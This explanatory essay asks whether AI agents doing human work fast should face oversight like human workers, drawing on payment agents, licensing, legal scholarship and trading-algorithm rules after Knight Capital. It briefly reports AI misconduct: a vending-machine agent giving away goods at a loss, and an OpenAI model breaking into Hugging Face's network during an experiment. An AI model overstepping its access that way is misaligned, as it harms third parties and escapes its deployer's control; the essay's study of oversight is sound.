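# Should AI agents that do human work at high speed face the oversight that people face?

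## What AI agents do, and what checks people at work face

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a person and pursues it through many steps, using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment account. Companies now use agents for work that until recently only people did, such as writing software, paying suppliers and drafting contracts. People who do such work face oversight, which means all the checks on an actor before, during and after its work. Whether agents should face at least as much oversight is an open question in AI governance, the study of the rules and institutions that control AI.

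Suppose a company gives a new accounts clerk and an AI agent the same access to its payment system. Both can read incoming invoices, match them against orders and prepare payments. The clerk supplied references. Her manager has limited how much she may approve, a colleague has to release the payments she prepares, and auditors will review the records at the end of the year. If she pays herself through a fake supplier, the company can dismiss her and prosecutors can charge her. There is no settled set of checks like this for the agent, and companies are working out their own.

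Coupa, which sells purchasing and payment software, has an AI agent that prepares payments but cannot release them without approval from a person or a separate system. In its first five weeks in use, the agent prepared 14 batches containing 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million, according to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*, a trade-press report of August 2026. A single approval covers a whole batch, which on average held about 170 payments worth $1.4 million.

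In a live pilot by Visa and the payment companies BILL and Billtrust, an AI agent pays invoices itself through the supplier's website once the buyer has approved them, as The Paypers' *Visa, BILL and Billtrust pilot agentic B2B payments* describes. The agent has its own registered identity, which the website can accept in place of a CAPTCHA (the puzzle that keeps software out), and controls tie each payment to the buyer's instruction. Other firms give agents company cards with spending limits and restrictions on merchants, as PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* reports. Finance chiefs remain cautious about wider powers. While 52% would use autonomous AI to recommend changes to cash holdings or the timing of payments, fewer than one in three would let it reallocate budgets. PYMNTS's *The $100 Million CFO's Playbook for Onboarding AI Agents* recommends caps on transactions,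 an audit trail, and the power to withdraw access instantly. The first two would be familiar to any accounts department, but the third may be less familiar.

### How an agent differs from a chatbot and from ordinary software

Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. On its own, the model only takes in and produces text. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report from Georgetown University, describes how developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a fairly simple program called scaffolding. The scaffolding gives the model a goal and instructions for using its tools. The model then produces a command, perhaps to open a web page or run some code. The scaffolding carries out the command and feeds the result back to the model, which produces the next command.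 In the payments case, the agent might fetch an invoice on one turn of this loop, look up the matching order on the next and compare the amounts on a third. The loop continues until the agent reaches the goal or gets stuck.

A chatbot only produces text. It can explain how to pay a supplier, but a person has to make the payment. For this reason, Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, calls language models "copilots" and agents "autopilots". Payroll programs have also moved money without a person for decades, but a programmer wrote out their steps in advance. An agent generates its own steps from the goal and changes them when something unexpected happens, such as an invoice arriving in the wrong currency. Its deployer (the company that puts it to work and gives it access) therefore cannot know in advance exactly what it will do.

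Toner and colleagues treat being an agent as a matter of degree, which depends on how complex the goal is, how open-ended the surroundings are, how far the system makes its own plans, and whether it acts directly or only advises. A chatbot that suggests tactics to a human hacker ranks low, a system that wins a staged hacking contest ranks higher, and one that plans and carries out a real break-in after one instruction ranks high on all four. An agent does not need a robot body, because it can order goods or hire people over the internet.

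In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. This goal leaves open which platforms the agent may use, when it must report back, and whether it may pass parts of the job to other agents. Anyone who hires a person to run a business faces similar questions. Lawyers have long used the word "agent" for a person who agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. Engineers have borrowed the word, but that does not settle whether an AI system can be an agent in the legal sense.

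### What agents can do at the end of 2026

At the 2024 workshop, participants asked an agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a November 2026 article in the newsletter One Useful Thing, describes a more demanding test. The writer told Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of the writer's time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales staff which park and water projects local governments are funding or designing. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues, and it drew up a marketing plan and prices. This is far more than the 2024 agent managed, though launching a business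 does not show that it will make $20,000.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built a broader measure, the Remote Labor Index, from 240 real freelance projects that took a person 29 hours on average. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* (2025) explains that experts compare each AI product with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The best system met this standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By 10 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3%, almost twice the share of the next model, according to Welingelichte Kringen's Dutch news report *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026). The test leaves out physical work, dealings with clients and projects that run for months, so these results don't apply to remote work as a whole.

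AI companies also measure agents on their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) relays the caution that part of the rise may reflect a change in the tasks researchers chose to hand over. It also reports that each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent working days per calendar day, and that two-thirds of them ran four or more agents at once at peak times.

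Completing many tasks is not enough to hold down a job. The research group Epoch AI tests models on work that its own staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results as it would grade a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models scored 65% on average in October. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, and found that none met Epoch's standard for employees.

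How agents fail also matters for oversight. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a 2025 trial in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office vending machine for a month. Claude found drinks that the staff wanted and adjusted its stock to their tastes. It also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and proposed to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The machine lost money. A later version, with better models and a second agent as its "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Newer models have overtaken both versions, and the sums were trivial, but the system's good results in one office did not predict how it would perform in another.

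### The checks on people

Someone who delegates work usually knows less about it than the person doing it, and the two may have different aims. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. Kolt lists the conventional remedies as incentives, monitoring and enforcement. In the workplace, these take the form of checks before people start, while they work and after they have acted.

Before someone starts work, employers check their qualifications and references, and for some jobs their criminal record. Some occupations also require a licence, which a public body grants after proof of competence and can withdraw. A certificate, which comes from a private body, shows knowledge or skill but gives no legal authority to practise. Licensing also bars unlicensed people from doing the work. In Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025), the law professor Rebecca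 Haw Allensworth explains that a bar association can order an unlicensed person who writes contracts for others to stop. She also saw Tennessee's board for alarm installers pursue someone who had installed a neighbour's doorbell camera.

Roughly three-quarters or more of workers in the United States do jobs that require no licence, and usually only the employer decides who can do those jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages* reports that 21.6% of employed people hold a licence. That includes people whose present job does not require the licence they have, such as a nurse who now sells software. Marketplace, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures, puts the share of jobs that require a licence at about one in four.

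A supervisor can check people's work as they do it and correct mistakes. Limits of authority cap the damage any one person can do. For example, a clerk may approve $5,000 but not $50,000. Two-person rules split a task so that nobody can finish it alone, so the employee who enters a new supplier's bank details should not also release the payment. Records let someone else reconstruct what happened.

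Later checks draw on those records. Auditors sample past transactions and trace them back to invoices and approvals. An employer can reprimand, demote or dismiss, and a licensing board can suspend or revoke a licence. Injured parties can sue, and prosecutors can bring charges if the conduct was criminal. These checks come too late to stop a misdirected payment, but people who expect an audit tend to behave differently while they work.

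People also restrain themselves and one another without any formal procedure. A clerk whose manager tells her to pay an invoice that looks forged may query it, refuse, or report it to someone more senior. She may do so because she thinks paying would be wrong or because she wants to protect her reputation. Employers rely on this restraint more than one would guess from their manuals. Fraud is much harder to keep going when five colleagues have to stay silent than when only one does.

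The mix of checks varies greatly by occupation. The table compares three occupations under US law and common practice. FINRA, in the middle column, is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

| | Surgeon | Stockbroker | Office clerk who prepares payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before work | Medical degree, years of supervised residency, state licence, hospital's review of past record | Exams, registration with FINRA and with states, fingerprint check | Interview and references, sometimes a criminal-record check |
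| During work | Operating team in the room, hospital's limits on which procedures the surgeon may perform, operation notes | Review of trades and messages by a supervisor at the firm, archive of both | Manager, approval limit, second person to release payments, system log |
| Afterwards | Review by fellow doctors, loss of licence, malpractice suits | FINRA fines or a ban from the industry, customers' claims in arbitration, prosecution for fraud | Audit, dismissal, prosecution for theft |
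| Licence holders in the wider occupational group, per Bureau of Labor Statistics | 71.3% of healthcare practitioners and technical staff | 14.7% of sales workers | 8.9% of office and administrative staff |

The percentages cover broad groups. Every practising surgeon needs a licence, and the sales figure includes shop assistants as well as brokers. Still, public or industry bodies decide who may operate on patients or sell shares, and they can end a surgeon's or broker's career. The clerk answers almost entirely to her employer, unless she breaks the law.

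Only 6.4% of people in computer and mathematical occupations hold a licence, compared with 59.8% in legal occupations. If AI agents faced the same oversight as people, they would therefore need very little formal permission to write code but a great deal to give legal advice.

"Comparable oversight" can also mean three things. Under the *same rules* reading, an agent that prepares payments faces the rules a clerk faces, including the approval limit and the requirement that a second person release the money. Under the *same function* reading, the rules may differ if they serve the same purpose. For example, a company might rely on instantly withdrawing an agent's access where it would rely on the threat of dismissal for a clerk. Under the *same result* reading, any rules are acceptable if they make the agent's work as safe as a competent clerk's. An agent can meet one standard and miss another.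 An agent held to every rule in the clerk's manual might still send more money to the wrong account than a competent clerk would.

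## The argument that the same work needs the same checks

An accounts clerk has an approval limit, and a second person releases the payments she prepares, because money can go to the wrong account. It can go there just as easily when an AI agent prepares the payment. The case for comparable oversight generalises from examples like this one:

1. AI agents do work that brings checks on the people who do it.
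2. Those checks exist because of the risks of the work, and not because the worker is human.
3. The speed and scale at which agents work make the risks at least as large.
4. Equivalent checks on agents are feasible and worth their cost.

Therefore, AI agents should face oversight comparable to the oversight of people.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. If the approval limit exists because a large misdirected payment is expensive, it should apply whether a person or an agent prepared the payment. But if it exists because clerks get tired or are tempted to steal, an agent might not need it.

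### Who argues this way

Few writers defend all four premises, but several defend the conclusion or something close to it. An opinion article in CDO Magazine, a trade publication for data executives, calls for a framework that holds agents to the same level of responsibility as the professionals whose tasks they perform. It points out that doctors, lawyers and therapists need a licence, while agents offer diagnoses and legal advice without one. The proposal is close to the *same rules* reading of "comparable".

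*Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article, proposes that the law impose duties on AI agents "of similar breadth" to those that bind people, and that it require developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders. The main concern is government use of agents. An official may refuse an unlawful order out of respect for the law, but an agent built only for loyalty would carry it out whenever breaking the law served its principal. *Law-Following AI* calls such agents "AI henchmen". The proposal combines two readings. Agents would follow many of the same laws as people (the *same rules*), but their design would provide much of the restraint that conscience and fear of prison provide in people (the *same function*). The case for requiring such design is strongest for government and other high-stakes uses, and the article leaves open where else it would be justified.

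In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes registering AI agents, as is already done for some professionals and companies. Doctors, lawyers and stockbrokers have to register, and the state can penalise them by revoking their registration. Companies register too, so that anyone who wants to sue one knows where to send the papers. Hadfield would also require businesses to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, so that revoking the registration would quickly cut the agent off from customers and suppliers.

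Hadfield's argument depends only on the *same function* reading, and a later article shows why the *same rules* would not work for agents. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose identity checks that get stricter as the stakes rise, as they do for people, who need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. But a person keeps one identity for life, whereas an operator can copy an agent, split it into versions or merge it with another. An identity system for agents would have to record which agents each one came from and work even for an agent that exists for 20 milliseconds.

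### Employee, product or person?

Premise 1 seems true at first. Agents prepare payments, write software and draft contracts, and people who do this work face checks. Epoch AI's tests showed that agents are still better at tasks than at whole jobs, but many checks apply to a single act. For example, a second person in the accounts department has to release a payment whether the chief accountant or a trainee prepared it.

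A more serious objection is that an agent doesn't do work in the sense that a person does. It is a tool, like a carpenter's saw, and nobody thinks saws should face the checks that carpenters face. On this view, a company with a payments agent is just using software to pay its suppliers, and any oversight should fall on the company and the software's maker.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, took this position at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026. He called agents "a product," MeriTalk reports, and argued that if a company builds one recklessly and it crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank, the people who made it should be responsible. The bill he has outlined would also apply to users who deploy agents recklessly.

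Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, reach a similar conclusion, but their complaint is that AI companies change their description of a system to suit the occasion. When a mother sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked with its chatbot for months, the company told a federal court that the chatbot's words were protected speech and that it offered a service, which would exempt it from product-liability law. The judge accepted neither argument. Air Canada went further in 2024, arguing before a Canadian tribunal that its customer-service chatbot was legally distinct from the airline and responsible for its own actions. Stanger and Schneier want a single rule that makes the companies that build or deploy a system liable for its outputs unless a person adopts those outputs as their own.

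Some experimental evidence also suggests that calling an agent an employee does harm. Emma Wiles of Boston University and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that 31% said their organisation already framed AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said it listed agents on its organisation chart. The researchers then gave managers five documents containing errors and 20 minutes to review as many as they could. They told one group that the documents were by an AI tool, another that they were by a human team member called Alex, and a third that they were by an AI team member called Alex-3. They obtained 813 reliable responses.

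Across the whole sample, the label made no statistically significant difference, but it did among managers whose companies already had agents on the organisation chart. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone* reports that, in this group, managers who believed an AI employee had done the work detected 16% fewer errors than those who believed it came from a tool, and were 44% more likely to pass the work on for further review. They also held themselves less accountable for the documents and the AI more accountable. Wiles's explanation is that people blame themselves for a mistake in a spreadsheet, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might think Steve had made the mistake.

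This evidence is weaker than some accounts suggest. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarises the researchers' article in *Harvard Business Review*, reports an 18% drop in the number of errors people found but does not mention that the effect appeared only in a subgroup. If 23% of the people in the experiment came from companies with agents on the organisation chart, that subgroup had fewer than 200 managers, split across three conditions. It would be good to repeat the experiment before companies change their organisation charts because of it.

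If the result holds up, though, it would count against the label "AI employee" more than against the checks. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found no comparable decline when managers thought a human employee had written the documents. Managers who read the work of an "AI employee" shifted some of the responsibility to it, as they might with a colleague, but scrutinized its work less than a colleague's. Anyone who wants agents' work to be checked like an employee's should probably avoid calling them employees.

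Some lawyers would instead give agents legal personhood, which would let them hold rights and duties in their own name, or put them inside a company that has it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) describes an "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. A person harmed by an agent could then sue a registered entity with identifiable assets, without first working out which AI caused the harm. On 29 May 2026 Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill to create companies run entirely by agents.

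In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), the economist Shruti Rajagopalan argues that the real question is enforcement, and that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Roman associations, corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, but in each case human officeholders acted for them, and the law could find, question, prosecute and replace those people. An AI agent can act without any legal status, sometimes with no identifiable person in the responsible position. Hadfield and colleagues see possible benefits in personhood but warn that companies might use it to shift their own liability onto an agent.

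None of these labels defeats premise 1. Products face many checks, and Hadfield lists cars, medical devices and pesticides among the goods that must be registered in the United States. The label does affect what is checked and when. Product rules mostly apply to a design before sale and to the maker after the product causes harm, whereas the clerk's checks apply to each payment. A well-tested agent could still include a payment for a forged invoice in a batch, so someone should check the batch before the money leaves. A company can keep that check and still regard the agent as a product.

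Schneier describes agents both as staff and as products. In *AI & Humans*, a January 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, he and Nathan Sanders advise managers to delegate to agents much as they would to staff, with clear objectives and boundaries. Ten months later, he wanted the companies behind agents to answer for them as products. These positions are compatible because the first concerns how to organise the work and the second concerns who pays when it goes wrong.

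The comparison with a saw is also poor, because a saw cannot choose its own actions. In July 2026, during what Stanger and Schneier call a poorly controlled experiment, an OpenAI model broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody at OpenAI explicitly chose the break-in. Premise 1 is therefore true if it means that agents do tasks that bring checks on people who do them. It does not have to mean that agents are colleagues.

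### Checks that depend on the worker being human

Premise 2 is hard to defend for checks that make sense only for people. US rules limit most lorry drivers to 11 hours of driving before they must rest, because tired drivers are more likely to crash. The risk to other road users comes from the lorry, but the rule addresses fatigue. Driving software doesn't get tired, so applying the rule to it would achieve nothing.

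Oaths are a similar case. CDO Magazine notes that AI systems take no oath to do no harm. A doctor's oath works, to the extent that it does, because she feels bound by it or because breaking it would shame her in front of other doctors. A developer could easily make an agent recite an oath, but that would not give the agent either reason to keep it.

Character tests are a harder case, because their purpose does apply to agents. Before admitting a new lawyer, bar authorities in the United States ask about past crimes, unpaid debts and dishonesty. They assume that someone who stole from a previous employer is more likely to steal from a client. Similar information about an agent would be useful, but an agent's record may be a worse guide to its future conduct, as the vending-machine agent's mixed results in two offices suggest. A developer can also replace the model inside an agent without changing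 the agent's name, so the record may describe a different model from the one now doing the work.

Other checks depend much less on who is working. Approval limits and records are equally useful whether a confused agent, a thief or a careless clerk prepared the payment. Requiring a second person to release a payment depends partly on who is working, because it deters theft by dishonest workers but also catches slips that any worker can make.

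Premise 2 is wrong because it assumes that risk depends only on the work. Risk depends on how bad a failure would be and how likely it is. The work largely determines how bad it would be. Sending $1 million to the wrong account, for example, does about as much damage whoever sends it. But the worker also affects how likely a failure is and what form it takes. Hospitals guard against fatigue in surgeons both because a surgical mistake can kill and because surgeons get tired.

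The examples better fit a weaker premise, that checks exist to keep the losses from a kind of work acceptably low, given how its workers tend to fail. Agents would still need checks, but the checks would have to suit how agents fail. This premise is enough to support the *same function* and *same result* readings. It does not support the *same rules* across the board, since some of the clerk's rules would be useless for an agent and the clerk's manual would not cover some of the agent's failures.

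### Abbott's principle of neutrality

Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, stated the idea behind premise 2 in general terms in his book *The Reasonable Robot* (2020). His principle of AI legal neutrality is that the law should not discriminate between AI and human behaviour. He argues that current law discriminates both against AI and in its favour. The law may keep a driverless vehicle off the road even if it is significantly safer than a human driver. A factory owner may replace a person with a machine that does the job less well because doing so saves tax.

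Abbott supports neutral treatment because it helps the law achieve its aims for people, not because it is fair to machines. He thinks that AI lacks humanlike consciousness and interests and does not morally deserve rights, and he does not argue for giving it legal personhood. Neutrality is only a default that good reasons can override, and he does not want it to come at the expense of transparency or accountability. For instance, society might send machines into a dangerous mine even though human miners are more efficient, or refuse to let an AI system choose military targets even though it is better at identifying them.

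Someone who accepts this neutral default needs a better reason than "it's only software" for treating the payments agent and the clerk differently. That helps the case for comparable oversight, but the default is equally useful to a company that wants fewer checks. If an agent made fewer payment errors than a competent clerk, the default would count against making the agent collect more approvals than she does. The default therefore supports about as much oversight as people face, and anyone who wants more needs a separate argument.

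The driving example also shows that Abbott needs the *same result* reading, since he objects to the ban because the vehicle would be safer than a person. But he compares one driver with another, which leaves out what happens when a single system drives a million cars. That question falls under premise 3.

### The dispute over double standards

Philosophers have debated the narrower question of whether AI systems should have to explain their decisions better than people do. Explanations matter for oversight because an auditor who finds an odd payment will want to know the reason for it.

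In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and three co-authors argue that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. A judge can give reasons for a sentence, but those reasons may rationalise a hunch, and nobody can inspect the brain process behind the decision. If we accept such reasons from a judge, we should accept similar ones from a machine. Zerilli and colleagues would base the standard on the stakes, so a parole decision would need far closer scrutiny than a film recommendation, whether a person or a machine made it. Their argument applies premise 2 to explanations and relies on the *same function* reading, since a system's report of how much weight it gave each factor does roughly the same job as a judge's reasons.

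Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied that reasons of this kind can miss what matters. Their example is the Boeing 737 Max that crashed in Indonesia in 2018, killing 189 people. The fault lay in a design that relied heavily on one sensor. An investigator would not find it by concluding only that the plane's stability software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. Engineers can examine and change a design in ways that nobody can examine and change a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh infer that people bear more responsibility for what their machines do than for what other people do. They conclude that machines should by default meet a higher standard, and that an explanation that does the same job as a person's is therefore sometimes not enough.

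In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill is willing to grant that people and AI systems are equally opaque, but he denies that they are opaque in the same way. Human minds evolved slowly and in similar surroundings, so their hidden workings are fairly uniform and the results are familiar. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different goals. Prejudiced officials tend to discriminate in ways that others have learned to look for, while a machine may find new ways to discriminate and to hide it. On discrimination, Hill wants the same result from both, and he expects machines to need more checks to achieve it.

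For today's agents, Hill's reply seems to me the better of the two. 

Programmers wrote the 737's software line by line and could trace the fault. Inspecting the design of a large AI model helps less because, as Hadfield notes, its workings run to hundreds of billions of steps that nobody can yet interpret. Familiarity, though, matters every day. A manager doesn't need to see inside a clerk's head to rule out the clerk doing most of what the vending-machine agent did. Hill's point is also temporary, as he more or less concedes. If one kind of AI changed slowly and people had watched it for long enough, the case for a higher standard would weaken.

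Zerilli and colleagues also considered the objection that machines need stricter treatment because nobody can punish them. They answered that punishment exists to counter the motives that lead people to do wrong, so a machine without such motives does not need it. That answer was reasonable for the tools they were writing about in 2019, which score loan applicants and defendants. It is less convincing for an agent that breaks into another company's network in pursuit of its goal, because something still has to stop the agent even if it has no greed or spite.

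### Hardoon's claim that people are checked too little

Most of these arguments use the checks on people as the benchmark for agents. Hardoon (2026), a former chief data officer of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, thinks this benchmark is too low. In *The ‘human exception’ in AI governance*, he complains that under AI rules, the software is scrutinised while the people around it are simply trusted, even though people get tired, follow the group and have conflicts of interest.

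His example is a call centre. Companies demand full transcripts from an AI voice agent, a switch to turn it off, and software that detects in real time when its behaviour drifts. The human operators who take the same calls mostly face occasional sampling and a supervisor's opinion. If the AI passes them too many difficult calls and they become tired or inconsistent, the company treats this as a minor operational problem, not a failure of oversight.

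Hardoon wants "entity agnostic" governance, which would judge people, AI systems and mixed teams by the same measures, such as stability and performance. This is the *same result* reading, but his remedies also bring in the *same rules*. Unusually, they do so by extending to people the monitoring that companies now demand of AI. Staff would face bias audits, limits on their authority and real-time monitoring for fatigue, like the systems in cars that prompt drowsy drivers to take a break. He expects employees and unions to resist. Abbott also foresaw that the law would sometimes need to treat people more like AI.

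The call-centre example shows that companies measure human operators less than AI ones, but not that they check people too little. Hardoon gives no error rates for either kind of operator. He also says little about the checks that leave no record, such as an operator's wish to keep her job or a colleague at the next desk who hears her being rude to a caller.

Employers also have a reason unrelated to risk to watch people less closely. Recording every keystroke takes away some of a clerk's privacy and dignity, but does no such harm to an agent. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention the human right to privacy as one possible justification for asking more transparency of machines. This also complicates premise 2, because some checks on people are lighter than the risks of the work would warrant, and they are lighter because the worker is human. An employer can accept lighter checks on people for this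 reason and still monitor everything an agent does.

Hardoon's complaint does affect what "comparable" should mean. Suppose a company's auditors sample one payment in 500 because checking more would take too many hours. If the company samples its agent's payments at the same rate, it keeps a limit set by the auditors' time, although software might check every payment cheaply. The same rules can therefore be too weak for an agent, as well as irrelevant to it.

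Premises 3 and 4 still need to be tested. It is a factual question whether speed and scale make the risks at least as large, and largely a factual question whether equivalent checks would work at a reasonable cost.

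## Speed and the rules for trading algorithms

Speed, the first half of premise 3, raises the risk of agents' work because a fast worker gets through more actions before anyone can step in. If a fault makes every action wrong, the damage is roughly:

*harm before anyone intervenes = rate of action × delay in noticing and stopping × harm per bad action*

Suppose an employee takes 20 consequential actions a day, such as releasing payments, and a manager checks them once a day. If the employee has misread an instruction, up to 20 bad payments go out before the manager finds the mistake. An agent that takes 10 such actions a minute, day and night, would take 14,400 between daily checks. Someone or something would have to check the agent every two minutes to keep that number at 20.

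The formula is only a rough guide. Few faults make every action wrong. If one action in a hundred is wrong, the daily check lets through 144 bad ones, while an employee with the same error rate makes about one mistake a week. Harm can also grow faster than the number of actions, as when a stream of mistaken orders pushes a share price further from where it should be. Sometimes speed hardly matters, because a single action, such as deleting the only copy of a customer database, does all the damage.

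Even so, the formula shows what a company can change. It can slow the agent down, though speed is much of the reason for using one. It can find and stop mistakes sooner, or limit what any one action can do, as the clerk's approval limit does. It can also cap the running total, for example by blocking payments once the agent has paid out $50,000 since the last check. That cap holds however fast the agent works. A manager with other duties can't inspect an agent's work every two minutes, but software can easily add up payments as they happen.

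Stock markets had this problem long before language models, because trading programs were already faster than human traders. The rules regulators wrote in response are probably the most developed example of oversight for fast machines.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange opened a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had changed its software to take part. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, described what went wrong in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

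The software was a router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Originally, a counter stopped Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked properly. The new code in 2012 reused a yes-or-no marker on orders, called a flag, that had once switched Power Peg on.

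In the last days of July, a technician missed one of the router's eight servers when installing the new code. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work. One technician could therefore change a system that handled about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, while many accounts departments require a second person to approve a clerk's $5,000 payment.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders with no counter to stop it. While processing 212 customer orders, the router made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks in roughly 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved more than 10% while Knight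 accounted for over half the trading, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

The router made almost 1,500 trades a second. It lost an average of only about $115 a trade, but at that rate the losses came to $10 million a minute.

Much of the delay came after people noticed something was wrong. From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

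Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router, so staff tried to repair it while it kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and Power Peg started running on those too.

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty was less than 3% of what the firm had already lost. Knight was risking its own money, so a larger threatened fine would probably not have made it much more careful, but a working limit on the router would have helped far more.

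### Rules for brokers, developers and algorithms

Knight had broken the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the SEC had adopted two years earlier in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, whether for themselves or for customers.

The rule mainly requires automatic checks on orders before they reach the market. The broker's systems must block any order that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or they duplicate earlier orders. Knight had some checks on orders entering the router but no adequate ones on orders leaving it. The SEC pointed out that Knight could have compared the orders going in with those coming out. With 212 going in and millions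 coming out, such a comparison would probably have stopped the router within seconds.

The broker has to keep these checks under its own control so that customers cannot switch them off. But guidance from the regulator's staff, as summarised by the National Law Review, lets a broker hand specific regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a broker, only if that customer is better placed to run them and is not trading for its own account.

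Every year the broker must review how well the checks work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Knight's case gives little support to these requirements. Its chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, after eight senior employees had signed similar statements, and all of them believed that Knight complied. The certificate was badly worded, but the review behind it had a more serious flaw. Compliance staff listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but didn't ask what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

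The rule still applies. An SEC proposal, *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (June 2026), would narrow one exception for brokers that route orders between markets but leave the limits and the yearly certification unchanged.

Since January 2017, FINRA, the private body that registers stockbrokers, has required anyone at a member firm who is primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly changing a trading algorithm to register as a securities trader. The requirement also covers anyone who supervises that work from day to day. Under the current text, FINRA's *1220. Registration Categories*, they must pass a general exam on the securities industry and a second one for traders. A 2026 amendment, described in the SEC's *Proposed Rule Change To Amend FINRA Rule 1210 (Registration Requirements)*, keeps the exams and only shortens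 the wait before someone who has failed can try again. In a filing that vLex reproduces, FINRA reasoned that better knowledge of securities law among developers could prevent some of the misconduct that algorithms cause, such as sending inaccurate orders or flooding markets with messages.

Under FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 16-21* (2016), a lead developer has to register, but a junior programmer on the same team normally does not. FINRA wants each firm to have at least one person who understands both the trading strategy and the code well enough to judge whether the algorithm will comply with the rules. The registration requirement applies to programs that can send orders but not to those that only suggest trades, which is close to the difference between an agent and a chatbot. A firm that buys its algorithm from another company still needs a registered trader to monitor it and remains responsible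 for what the algorithm does.

The European Union's rules, which are part of MiFID II, its main law on financial markets, go into more detail about daily operation. Most of that detail is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). A firm must test a trading algorithm away from the live market before using it, and a person designated by senior management must authorise its use. The firm must limit the number and value of the algorithm's orders, the size of its positions and the number of markets it trades in. A designated person must also review each material change to the live system, which might have caught the server that Knight missed. Once a year, the firm must test whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months.

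Both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk team must monitor it in real time while it trades, according to the article reproduced by Better Regulation, a legal database. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds, according to the handbook of the FCA, Britain's financial regulator. The firm must also be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders on every market immediately, an ability the rules call "kill functionality". ESMA (2017), the EU's markets regulator, considers it essential for when an algorithm does not behave as expected.

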